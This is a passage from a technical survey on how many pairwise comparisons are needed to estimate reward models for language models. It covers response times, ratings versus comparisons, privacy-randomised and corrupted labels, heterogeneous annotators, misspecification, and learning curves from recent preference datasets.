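Write Y = 1 if the annotator picks the first response and Y = -1 otherwise, and let T be the decision time. Leaving out a term that doesn't involve t, the log-likelihood of the choice and the time together is

Yt/2 - t²T/8.

This is quadratic in t, with second derivative -T/4, so the information from a comparison is xxᵀ/4 times the mean decision time. Choices alone give F'(t)·xxᵀ. The loss in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) is also quadratic, with coefficients given by the choice and the time, and it gives a rate of 1/n under the drift-diffusion model.

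If every pair in the data has a reward difference of t or -t, the large-sample errors are:

| Reward difference | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4d/n | 4d/n |
| 2 | 9.5d/n | 5.3d/n |
| 5 | 150d/n | 10d/n |
| 10 | 22,000d/n | 20d/n |

Response times don't help when annotators are indifferent, but they make the number of comparisons needed grow linearly rather than exponentially with the reward difference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove a similar improvement for an estimator that doesn't need specially chosen pairs. The estimator first fits a rough reward model and a rough prediction of the mean decision time. It then fits the reward model again, using a loss designed so that small errors in the first step have only a second-order effect on the result. When all pairs have the same absolute reward difference,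 the estimator's large-sample error equals the one in the table.

The lower bound for choices still holds, because these methods use additional data. They also require a detailed model of how people decide. The recorded time includes reading, which has to be subtracted. Near θ\* = 0, maximising the quadratic likelihood above would halve the estimated weights if the reading time left after subtraction were as long as the mean decision time. Sawarni and colleagues show that their own loss is much less sensitive to errors in this subtraction, but they note that reading time may depend on the text in language tasks, while researchers often treat it as constant in vision tasks. If it takes a minute to read two long answers and two seconds to decide, even a small error in the predicted reading time could hide the differences in decision time. Their experiments use synthetic and semi-synthetic data,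 including preferences between images.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) takes a more cautious approach and uses only the order of the times. It sorts comparisons into groups within which times should be comparable, such as all comparisons by one annotator. It then ranks each group from fastest to slowest and fits a Plackett-Luce model to that ranking, so that faster choices tend to get larger reward differences. It also places an extra item with a fixed score of zero last in every ranking, which pushes the preferred response's reward above the other's. With one comparison per group, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

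In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match a Bradley-Terry fit to the full dataset. The improvement disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times. However, they measure how well the method learns preference strength by the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of reward differences. Doubling all the predicted rewards doesn't change this correlation, so a good score doesn't guarantee a small covariance-weighted error. For language models, they used agreement between annotators instead of response times. This requires several judgements per pair, which means extra annotation unless a developer already collects them.

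### Ratings instead of comparisons

The error has the same order in d and n with noisy ratings from 0 to 100 as with pairwise comparisons. Each rating, like the numerical reports in the earlier comparison with linear regression, gives a fixed amount of information about the item's score, equal to 1/s² if the noise has variance s².

Suppose there are d items with separate scores. With n ratings spread evenly, each item gets n/d of them, so its estimate has variance s²d/n. With n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs and scores close together, the variance per item is about 2d/n. Ratings are therefore better if s is below about 1.4, on the scale where a reward difference of 1 means a 73% preference. Added over the items, both errors are of order d²/n. (Shah and colleagues print d/n for the summed error in their proposition on ratings, but their own theorem for the plain squared error gives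 d²/n.)

Whether ratings or comparisons are better therefore depends on how noisy each is and how long each takes. Shah and colleagues measured noise and time on Mechanical Turk. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers and randomly assigned each worker to give either ratings or comparisons. They converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted ties as half an error.

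| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of sounds | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
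| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their error rates measure how often workers disagreed. Comparisons were faster than ratings in every task and had lower error rates in all but the tagline task. If people compared items by rating each one internally, comparing would not be more accurate than rating, so Shah and colleagues conclude that people judge pairs in some other way.

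Converting ratings to an order puts them at a disadvantage because it discards the size of the differences. In a second test, Shah and colleagues fitted scores directly to the comparisons and to the ratings, using answers from five workers at a time. The mean squared error was 0.17 for comparisons and 0.33 for ratings on city distances, and 0.44 and 0.51 on sounds. On spelling, the two were nearly equal, at 0.36 and 0.35. Comparisons were therefore about as accurate as ratings or more accurate in these three tasks, and they took workers less time. Of the seven tasks, the tagline task is the closest to judging written responses, and comparisons had no advantage in accuracy there.

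### Randomised and corrupted answers

Annotators may not want a developer to know what they prefer. One protection is randomised response, in which each annotator reports the true choice with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. A small ε, the privacy budget, means strong protection. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that if annotators' answers must be private before they reach the developer, every estimator has a worst-case error of at least a constant times

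d/n + d/((e^ε-1)²n).

Privacy adds the second term. The proof covers all ways of randomising the answers, and randomly flipping them comes within a constant factor of the lower bound when the reward and feature bounds are fixed.

Let p = 1/(1+e^ε) be the probability of a flip. The reported choice favours the first response with probability p + (1-2p)F(t), so the effect of any change in the reward is multiplied by 1-2p. Near θ\* = 0 the noise in the answers stays the same, so the information is multiplied by (1-2p)².

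| Privacy budget ε | Flipped answers | Comparisons needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 27% | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 400 |

The same calculation applies to annotators who press the wrong button at a known rate. These flips remove much more information from lopsided pairs than from balanced ones. With 10% flips, a balanced pair needs 1.6 times as many comparisons as it would without them, but a pair with a reward difference of 5 needs 22 times as many. Nearly all the information in such a pair comes from the rare cases where the annotator prefers the worse response, and accidental flips far outnumber those cases.

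A developer also has to allow for the flips when fitting. If 10% of answers are flips and the developer uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on many comparisons of one pair, a reward difference of 5 is estimated as 2.1, and no difference is estimated as larger than log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. Chowdhury and colleagues correct this by maximizing a different objective, which for each pair is 1-p times the log-likelihood of the reported choice minus p times the log-likelihood of the opposite choice, where p is the flip probability. Averaged over the flips, this equals 1-2p times the log-likelihood of the true choice, so both have the same maximizer. Putting the flip probability into the likelihood is more direct, but their guarantee for that method requires ε > 2LB.

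Privacy adds less error if annotators trust the developer with their raw answers and want protection only from people who see the fitted model. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the square root of the error then gains a term proportional to 1/(εn), with a factor that depends on d. For fixed d and ε, this term shrinks faster than √(d/n), so privacy barely increases the error when the dataset is large enough.

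Corruption of unknown form is worse, because more data can't remove its effect. Suppose there is one feature, with x = 1 in every pair, and an attacker replaces a random 5% of the answers with answers of their choice. Without the attacker, annotators prefer the first response 52.6% of the time if θ\* = 0.105 and 47.4% of the time if θ\* = -0.105. If the attacker votes for the second response when θ\* is positive and for the first when it is negative, the reported rate is exactly 50% in both cases. No estimator can then tell the two cases apart, so the worst-case squared error is at least 0.105² ≈ 0.011 for every n. Without corruption, maximum likelihood with 1,000 features reaches that error near θ\* = 0 with about 360,000 comparisons.

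### Annotators with different preferences

So far all annotators have shared one θ\*. If m annotators each have their own θ\*, there are md weights to estimate, and each annotator provides only n/m comparisons. Applying the sign tests from the proof of the d/n bound to every annotator shows that the worst-case error, averaged over annotators, is at least 0.30·dm/n, provided each has made enough comparisons for the bound to apply.

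For example, suppose 50 annotators each make 1,000 comparisons, there are 100 features and rewards are small. Fitting each annotator separately gives a mean squared error of about 4·100/1,000 = 0.4. Pooling all 50,000 comparisons reduces the error in the shared part of the reward to 0.008, but leaves out how annotators differ. Pooling therefore predicts a typical annotator's reward differences better if that annotator's true reward differences deviate from the shared ones by less than about 0.39 in mean square. Penalising each annotator's deviation from the shared weights would usually do better than either method.

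Sawarni and colleagues assume one reward function for everyone, with features that capture any differences between users. This works only if the features combine properties of annotators with properties of responses. An annotator's age is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in x if it is a feature on its own. Age multiplied by response length doesn't cancel, and its weight describes how the preference for long responses changes with age. With q annotator properties, there are up to q additional weights for each original feature.

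If a developer fits one reward to annotators who disagree, the fitted reward differs from their average reward. Suppose the reward depends on one feature, and the first response in every pair scores 1 higher on it than the second. A third of annotators give the feature a weight of 6 and the rest give it -1.2, so the average weight is 1.2. The first group prefers the first response 99.8% of the time and the second group prefers it 23% of the time, which makes 48.7% overall. The fitted weight therefore converges to -0.05, opposite in sign to the average. This happens because a choice probability can't exceed 1, so strong preferences count for little more than moderate ones.

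### Nonlinear rewards

When training also adjusts the features, the reward is a nonlinear function of its parameters. The usual analysis replaces φ with the gradient of the reward with respect to the parameters, evaluated at θ\*. Σ then measures how much these gradients differ between the two responses in each pair. Let b₁ be the largest length of the gradient and b₂ a bound on the second derivatives, which is 0 for linear rewards. Zhu and colleagues bound the squared error, weighted by Σ + λI, by a constant times

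(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (λ + b₂/γ + b₁b₂B)·B².

The terms with b₂ don't shrink as n grows. They come from approximating the reward by a linear function around θ\*. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a bound for nonlinear rewards can tend to zero.

Chen and colleagues prove such a bound. They derive a quadratic inequality for the error, which implies that the error is either below a small root of order √(d/n) or above a much larger one. They rule out the second case by assuming a reward bound B so small that no two allowed parameters are that far apart. They also require n to be large enough and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ to be positive.

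The condition on B is very strict. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is at most 4b₁²/d, and substituting this into their condition gives

B < b₁/(4b₂d),

whatever λ is. Any two allowed parameters are at most 2B apart, so the gradient can change by less than b₁/(2d) between them. With a million parameters, that is less than one part in two million of b₁. The theorem thus covers rewards that are almost linear over the allowed parameters, as might happen if training barely moves them from a good starting point (and we measure B from there).

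The condition on Σ also excludes most large networks. The rank of Σ can't exceed n, so Σ has an eigenvalue of zero when the network has more parameters than there are comparisons. Such a network can still learn good rewards, since many different parameters can give the same reward function. Error in the parameters is therefore the wrong quantity to bound. The results with log N, for N candidate reward functions, instead bound the error in the rewards themselves, and these bounds depend on the size of the function class rather than the number of parameters.

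### Choices that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model

Let pᵢ be the true probability that annotators prefer the first response in pair i, with no assumption about where it comes from. As the data grow, the average Bradley-Terry loss approaches the average over pairs of

(entropy of pᵢ) + KL(pᵢ, F(θ·xᵢ)).

Zhu and colleagues use this decomposition to show that θ\* minimises the expected loss when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, even for nonlinear rewards. The algebra is the same for any pᵢ. The entropy doesn't depend on θ, so maximum likelihood converges to the allowed parameter whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones in average KL divergence. Call it θ°. If no limit on θ is active, setting the gradient to zero gives

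average over i of (pᵢ - F(θ°·xᵢ))·xᵢ = 0.

The fitted model therefore exactly reproduces the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses in the data, but it may get the probability for every individual pair wrong.

The variance of θ̂ around θ° still shrinks like 1/n, so the estimates can look precise, but the gap between θ° and what the developer wanted to know does not shrink as n grows. The usual standard errors can also be wrong, because the inverse information matrix equals the large-sample covariance only when the model's choice probabilities are right.

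θ° also depends on which pairs are in the data. Suppose the reward depends on a single feature and annotators pick the better response 75% of the time, however large the gap. If the responses in every pair differ by 1, the fitted weight converges to log 3 ≈ 1.10. If they all differ by 3, it converges to 0.37, and an equal mixture gives 0.45. The choice of pairs would affect only the precision of the estimate if the Bradley-Terry model held, but here it changes the value that the estimate converges to. A design with the largest possible feature differences would give the smallest weight, which would underestimate how often annotators pick the better response in every pair with a smaller difference.

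Preferences can also be cyclic. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. No assignment of rewards can reproduce this. If each response has its own score and each pair is compared equally often, maximum likelihood gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. The average log-loss on new choices is then log 2 ≈ 0.69, the same as if annotators chose at random. To distinguish cyclic preferences from random choices, a developer needs repeated judgements of the same pair. With 400 of them, the observed win rate has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, so 70% would be easy to distinguish from 50%.

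## How much preference data does a language-model reward model need?

When a developer freezes a language model and fits only a linear last layer, the theory gives a rough number of comparisons. Maximum likelihood has an error of about 4d/n if annotators are nearly indifferent. Getting the root-mean-square (RMS) error of the reward differences down to ε therefore takes about

n = 4d/ε²

comparisons. Per feature this is 4/ε², or 16 comparisons for ε = 0.5 and 400 for ε = 0.1.

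### From error to number of comparisons

Gemma 2B represents a prompt and response as 2,048 numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B represents them as 4,096. The table's second column gives the predicted preference probability for two responses with equal true rewards when the estimated reward difference is too high by ε.

| RMS error ε | Prediction for a tie | Excess log-loss | Comparisons, d = 2,048 | Comparisons, d = 4,096 |
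|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.125 | 8,200 | 16,400 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.031 | 32,800 | 65,500 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.005 | 205,000 | 410,000 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.001 | 819,000 | 1.64 million |

With 4,096 features, 65,500 comparisons leave an error of about 12 percentage points in the probability of a near-tie, and 1.64 million reduce it to 2.5 points. F is flatter for a pair with a true reward difference of 2, so the same reward errors shift the probability by about 5 points and 1 point, respectively. At n = 80,000, the expected excess log-loss, d/(2n), is about 0.026, compared with a total log-loss of 0.69 from predicting 50% for every pair.

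These are idealised calculations, not proven minimums for a real reward model. They assume fixed features, a linear reward, independent Bradley-Terry choices and small reward differences. The first row has only four comparisons per feature, which is too few for the large-sample formula. The proof with sign tests gives a much lower minimum. With 4,096 features, it shows that no method can guarantee ε = 0.5 with fewer than about 4,900 comparisons, provided the proof's condition on n holds.

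Whether a given ε is good enough depends on how large the true reward differences are. Suppose they are normally distributed with standard deviation s = 1.5. The true reward then agrees with 73.4% of annotators' choices. An estimate with ε = 0.5 puts about 10% of pairs in the wrong order, but most of these are near-ties, so it still agrees with 71.9% of choices. Accuracy on held-out choices is thus a blunt measure of the error in the rewards. (With s = 1.5 many pairs are lopsided, which raises the error to about 5.7d/n and the number of comparisons for ε = 0.5 from 65,500 to 93,000.)

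If s is 0.25, the true reward agrees with only 55% of choices, and a model with error ε = 0.5 does worse than one that always predicts 0, which has an RMS error of 0.25. Reducing the error to 0.125, half of s, requires 256 comparisons per feature, or about a million for 4,096 features.

A small pilot in which two annotators independently judge the same pairs is enough to estimate s. They agree on about 59% of the pairs when s = 1 and 65% when s = 1.5.

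### The calculation for a real dataset

The formula 4d/ε² counts every feature equally, although some features hardly vary. If the features are frozen, a developer can get a better estimate by computing the feature covariance Σ, which requires responses but no preference labels.

*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset suitable for this calculation, built from the same helpfulness and harmlessness prompts that Shen and colleagues used in their experiments. It contains 2,048 numbers from Gemma 2B for each response. Each of the two tasks has 40,000 prompts with ten responses per prompt, which gives 1.8 million possible pairs of responses to the same prompt.

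1. Draw pairs in the way the annotation project will draw them, and compute their feature differences.
2. Compute Σ from these differences, and use a standard routine to find its eigenvalues κⱼ.
3. Choose the typical size b of a weight. If reward differences have standard deviation s, then b² = s²/tr(Σ) is consistent with that.
4. For a planned n, compute the effective dimension d_eff = sum over j of κⱼ/(κⱼ + 4/(nb²)). The expected error is about 4·d_eff/n. Increase n until this is below ε².
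5. For a direction of interest v, compute the standard error √(vᵀ(nΣ/4 + I/b²)⁻¹v).

Step 4 describes a fit with a penalty of 1/b² on the squared length of θ, averaged over weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation b. It replaces the 4π² in the earlier lower bound with 4, so it estimates a good method's average performance rather than its worst-case guarantee. In step 5, v could be the average feature vector of a trained policy's responses minus that of the original model's. Once some labels are available, J(θ̂) should replace nΣ/4, because it also accounts for pairs in which one response is strongly favored.

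Take d = 4,096 and s = 1, and compare three possible patterns of eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalue κⱼ | Effective dimension at n = 65,536 | RMS error at n = 65,536 | Comparisons for ε = 0.5 | Comparisons for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all j | 3,277 | 0.45 | 49,000 | 1.62 million |
| Proportional to 1/j | 2,156 | 0.36 | 17,700 | 1.57 million |
| Proportional to 1/j² | 154 | 0.10 | 80 | 58,000 |

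In the last row, 4,096 features behave like 154, and an RMS error of 0.1 takes 58,000 comparisons instead of 1.64 million. An error of 0.5 takes only about 80, since five directions account for most of the variation in reward. With eigenvalues proportional to 1/j, the saving is large for a rough estimate and almost disappears for a precise one, because a precise estimate needs nearly all the directions. (All these figures treat annotators as nearly indifferent. With s = 1 the true numbers are about a fifth higher.)

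The eigenvalues of the feature covariance also affect how quickly the error falls with n. When the jth eigenvalue is proportional to 1/j², the effective dimension grows like √n, so the squared error falls like 1/√n and halving it takes four times as much data. The error falls like 1/n only once n is large enough for the effective dimension to approach d. A learning curve flatter than 1/n can therefore occur even when the reward is linear and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

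A small average error can hide large errors in particular directions. Scale the features so that tr(Σ) = 1, which makes b = 1, and let v have length 1, about the length of a typical feature difference. For eigenvalues proportional to 1/j² and n = 65,536, the standard errors are:

| Direction of v | Standard error of the reward difference |
|---|---|
| 1st eigenvector | 0.01 |
| 10th | 0.10 |
| 100th | 0.71 |
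| 1,000th | 0.995 |

Without any data, the standard error would be 1 in every direction. If training moves a policy along the 1,000th eigenvector, 65,536 comparisons provide almost no information about whether its responses improve.

The effective dimension is small partly because of Σ and partly because step 3 gives all weights the same typical size, which assumes that directions with little variance contribute little to the reward. If annotators care a lot about something that rarely differs between two responses, such as a single wrong digit, the estimate of how much data we need will be too low. If we rescaled every direction to the same variance before choosing b, we would be back in the first row of the table of eigenvalue patterns. It therefore makes sense to repeat the calculation with a larger b for features we know annotators care about.

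### Learning curves from 2025 and 2026

Some preference datasets are now far larger than the 100,000 comparisons that Scheid and colleagues (2024) gave as the usual maximum. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used fewer comparisons but varied their number systematically.

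| Work | Comparisons | What training changed | Source of the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, *Reusing Embeddings* | 500 to 10,000 | A small network on 2,048 frozen features | A reward model, with added errors |
| Aouad and colleagues | 600 to 300,000 | All parameters, 0.6 to 4 billion | A reward model with 70 billion parameters |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 15 million | Models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | Votes by forum users |
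| Liu and colleagues | Up to 26 million, plus 14 million in one experiment | Models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Public datasets, checked by people and language models |

*Reusing Embeddings* comes closest to the setting of the theory. Its main reward model is a three-layer network with fewer than 600,000 weights. The largest training set has about five comparisons per feature, where an unpenalised linear fit would do badly, yet the small network beat a fully trained GPT-2 in every setting. On harmlessness it also matched Gemma 2B fine-tuned as a reward model, but on helpfulness it did worse than that model, which gained more from additional and cleaner labels. We would expect this if the frozen features omit something that matters for helpfulness, because training only the head leaves fewer parameters to estimate but its accuracy levels off earlier.

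Aouad and colleagues measured how good a response the reward model can select. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses and split them into 300 pairs. After training, they used the reward model to choose the best of N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gain in true reward across all values of N. True reward is measured by the 70-billion-parameter model that supplied the labels.

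The gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M explained 99.0%, which was statistically indistinguishable from √(log M). For the two larger models, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The trend persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. Gao and colleagues had earlier varied the amount of data in their work on overoptimisation, but found no simple formula for its effect.

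This slow growth is compatible with a squared error of order d/n, because the gain from selecting a response is a different quantity. With fixed features and a linear reward, the gain would rise with M and then level off near the gain from selecting with the true reward. None of the four curves that Aouad and colleagues compared levels off, so their experiment doesn't test this prediction. Their theory instead assumes that each response has its own independent reward, so comparisons can only identify good responses among those already compared. With a linear reward, comparisons also help score new responses.

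The number of training updates also grew with the size of the dataset. Each update used 600 comparisons and training made one pass through the data, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Some of the improvement with M may therefore come from longer optimisation rather than more information. A test of the statistical rate would train on each dataset until the fit stops improving.

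Wang and colleagues also made a single pass, and their results depended strongly on the test:

- On responses with deliberate flaws, such as inserted factual errors, the test loss fell like a power of the number of pairs for every model size.
- On questions with a correct answer, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on others, including a set of graduate-level science questions. The smallest model didn't improve on any.
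- On subjective preferences, the loss soon stopped falling or even rose, for all sizes.

A power law can have any exponent, so finding one on flawed responses is not evidence for 1/n in particular. For subjective choices, the randomness in the choices sets a floor on the total loss. One has to subtract that floor before checking whether the remaining loss halves when the data double.

Liu and colleagues compared the effects of adding curated and uncurated preference pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on a model trained on their initial set, which they built from a public collection of 80,000 pairs. Scores kept rising when they added curated pairs. In the final training run of an early version, an 8-billion-parameter model overtook the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters, after training on about 290,000 curated pairs. The finished 8-billion-parameter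 model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Under the idealised formula, a linear head on 4,096 frozen features would have an RMS error of about 0.24 after 290,000 comparisons and 0.025 after 26 million. With s = 1.5, estimation error at 290,000 comparisons would lower its accuracy by only about half a percentage point on pairs like those in the data. The later gains must therefore come mostly from something other than lower estimation error, such as better features, more kinds of pairs, cleaner labels or longer training.

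A developer with frozen features can test the 1/n law by fitting the head on 80,000 comparisons, fitting it again on 160,000 from the same source, and comparing the two fits on new prompts. If d = 4,096 and the large-sample formula holds, the log-loss should fall by about 0.013, which roughly 1,400 test pairs are enough to detect at three standard errors. Accuracy should rise by about 0.7 percentage points if s = 1.5, and detecting that takes about 13,000 test pairs.

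### What lowers the number of comparisons

Training on related data first can greatly reduce the number of new comparisons needed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on three preference datasets, starting once from the ordinary language model and once from the version trained on 15 million forum pairs. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the reward model picked the right response, adjusted for length and formatting.

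| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Human preferences, without and with forum training | Mathematics, without and with forum training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8, 66.7 | 69.9, 77.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1, 66.9 | 72.8, 78.2 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1, 68.9 | 79.4, 83.0 |

With forum training, 7,000 pairs gave almost the same accuracy in mathematics as 800,000 pairs without it. The three datasets differ in content and quality as well as size, so the rows don't form a clean learning curve, but they show that the number of features is a poor guide to how much data is needed. The model's last layer takes 8,192 features as input, more than the number of pairs in HelpSteer2. An unpenalised linear head would therefore separate that dataset perfectly even if the labels were random, yet the trained model predicts new choices far better than chance.

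One explanation is that earlier training arranges the features so that a few high-variance directions determine most of the reward, which reduces the effective dimension. Pretraining on forum data also uses data, so this reduces the number of new labels needed but not the total amount of data.

Labels from a language model also reduce the number of human comparisons needed, at least for a rough estimate. They are cheap, and a model can be more consistent than a group of annotators. But more of them only bring the estimate closer to the labelling model's preferences. Suppose the labelling model's reward differences deviate from the annotators' by 0.3 in RMS. With 4,096 features, an unlimited number of model labels then gives the same error as 4·4,096/0.3² ≈ 182,000 human comparisons. If fewer human comparisons are available, model labels could be the better choice.

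The ablations of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. Filtering additional pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while annotators with detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools added 3.2. The number of labels was similar in these comparisons, so the differences reflect label quality, which n in the formula doesn't capture.

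If the labelling model always picks the response it scores higher, as in the main experiment of Aouad and colleagues, a linear head can learn the order of responses from fewer comparisons than it would need with noisy choices. But these choices contain no information about the scale of the rewards.

### What raises it

Training the features gives the model more to learn as well as a better starting point. For a general smooth reward, the guarantees are extremely weak. Sun and colleagues prove a bound for neural networks on fixed embeddings in *Rethinking Reward Modeling*. It falls, apart from logarithms, like n to the power

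-(1+α)β/((1+α)β + d),

where β measures how smooth the reward is and α how rarely choice probabilities are close to 0 or 1. With d = 2,048, β = 2 and α = 1, the exponent is about -0.002, so halving the bound would take 2⁵¹³ times as much data. Real networks plainly learn faster, which means that real rewards have much more structure than smoothness. The bound can't tell a developer how many comparisons to buy.

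Ordinary disagreement between annotators is already part of 4d/n. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the choice model by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to the reward of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the share of annotators who prefer the first response equals F of the reward difference. The biases must also be independent across comparisons.

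That last condition fails when one person makes many comparisons. Someone who likes short answers will like them in every pair. Suppose annotators' personal reward differences vary around the population average with standard deviation 1 in some direction, and 50 people make all the comparisons. Their average preference then differs from the population's by about 1/√50 ≈ 0.14, however many comparisons each person makes. To reach ε = 0.1 in this direction, a developer needs at least 100 annotators.

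Repeated prompts can cause a similar problem, because an annotator who misunderstands a prompt may misjudge every pair that belongs to it. If the choices are independent, repetition is harmless in the theory, since Σ already accounts for similar feature differences. But if a prompt has k pairs with nearly the same x, and their label errors have correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (k-1)ρ times as large as for independent labels. With 300 pairs per prompt and ρ = 0.05, this factor is about 16, so 300,000 comparisons would be as informative as about 19,000 independent ones. Aouad and colleagues simulate independent label noise, so their results don't have this problem, but human annotators' errors may be correlated. Resampling whole prompts or whole annotators, instead of single comparisons, gives standard errors that account for the correlation.

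New prompts and responses raise the number further when they differ from the training data. If the test pairs have feature covariance Σ_test, the large-sample error near θ\* = 0 is

(4/n)·tr(Σ_test Σ⁻¹),

which equals 4d/n when the two covariances are the same. Suppose a tenth of the directions vary 20 times as much in the test pairs, and the rest vary equally in both. The trace is then 2.9d, and the number of comparisons for ε = 0.5 with 4,096 features rises from 65,500 to 190,000. A developer can compute this trace before collecting labels, using responses from the model that the reward will later score.

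How developers construct the pairs also matters. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies datasets built by sampling N responses and using the best one. It analyses how this choice affects the reward that a Bradley-Terry fit learns, the gaps between responses, and how well the comparisons connect the responses. All three depend on N, so two datasets of equal size can differ in which reward the fit estimates and how precisely they determine it.

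The source of the pairs can matter as much as their number. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Its accuracy on a standard benchmark was 84% with StackExchange, 77% with Reddit and 69% with Quora.

No number of comparisons is enough if the test labels reflect different preferences from the training labels. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why the loss on subjective preferences stopped falling. Their models relied less on length and formatting as training continued, but some of the test labels came from chatbot arena users and from GPT-4, and both tended to favour longer or more elaborate answers. After adjusting for style, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but more training pairs still didn't help.
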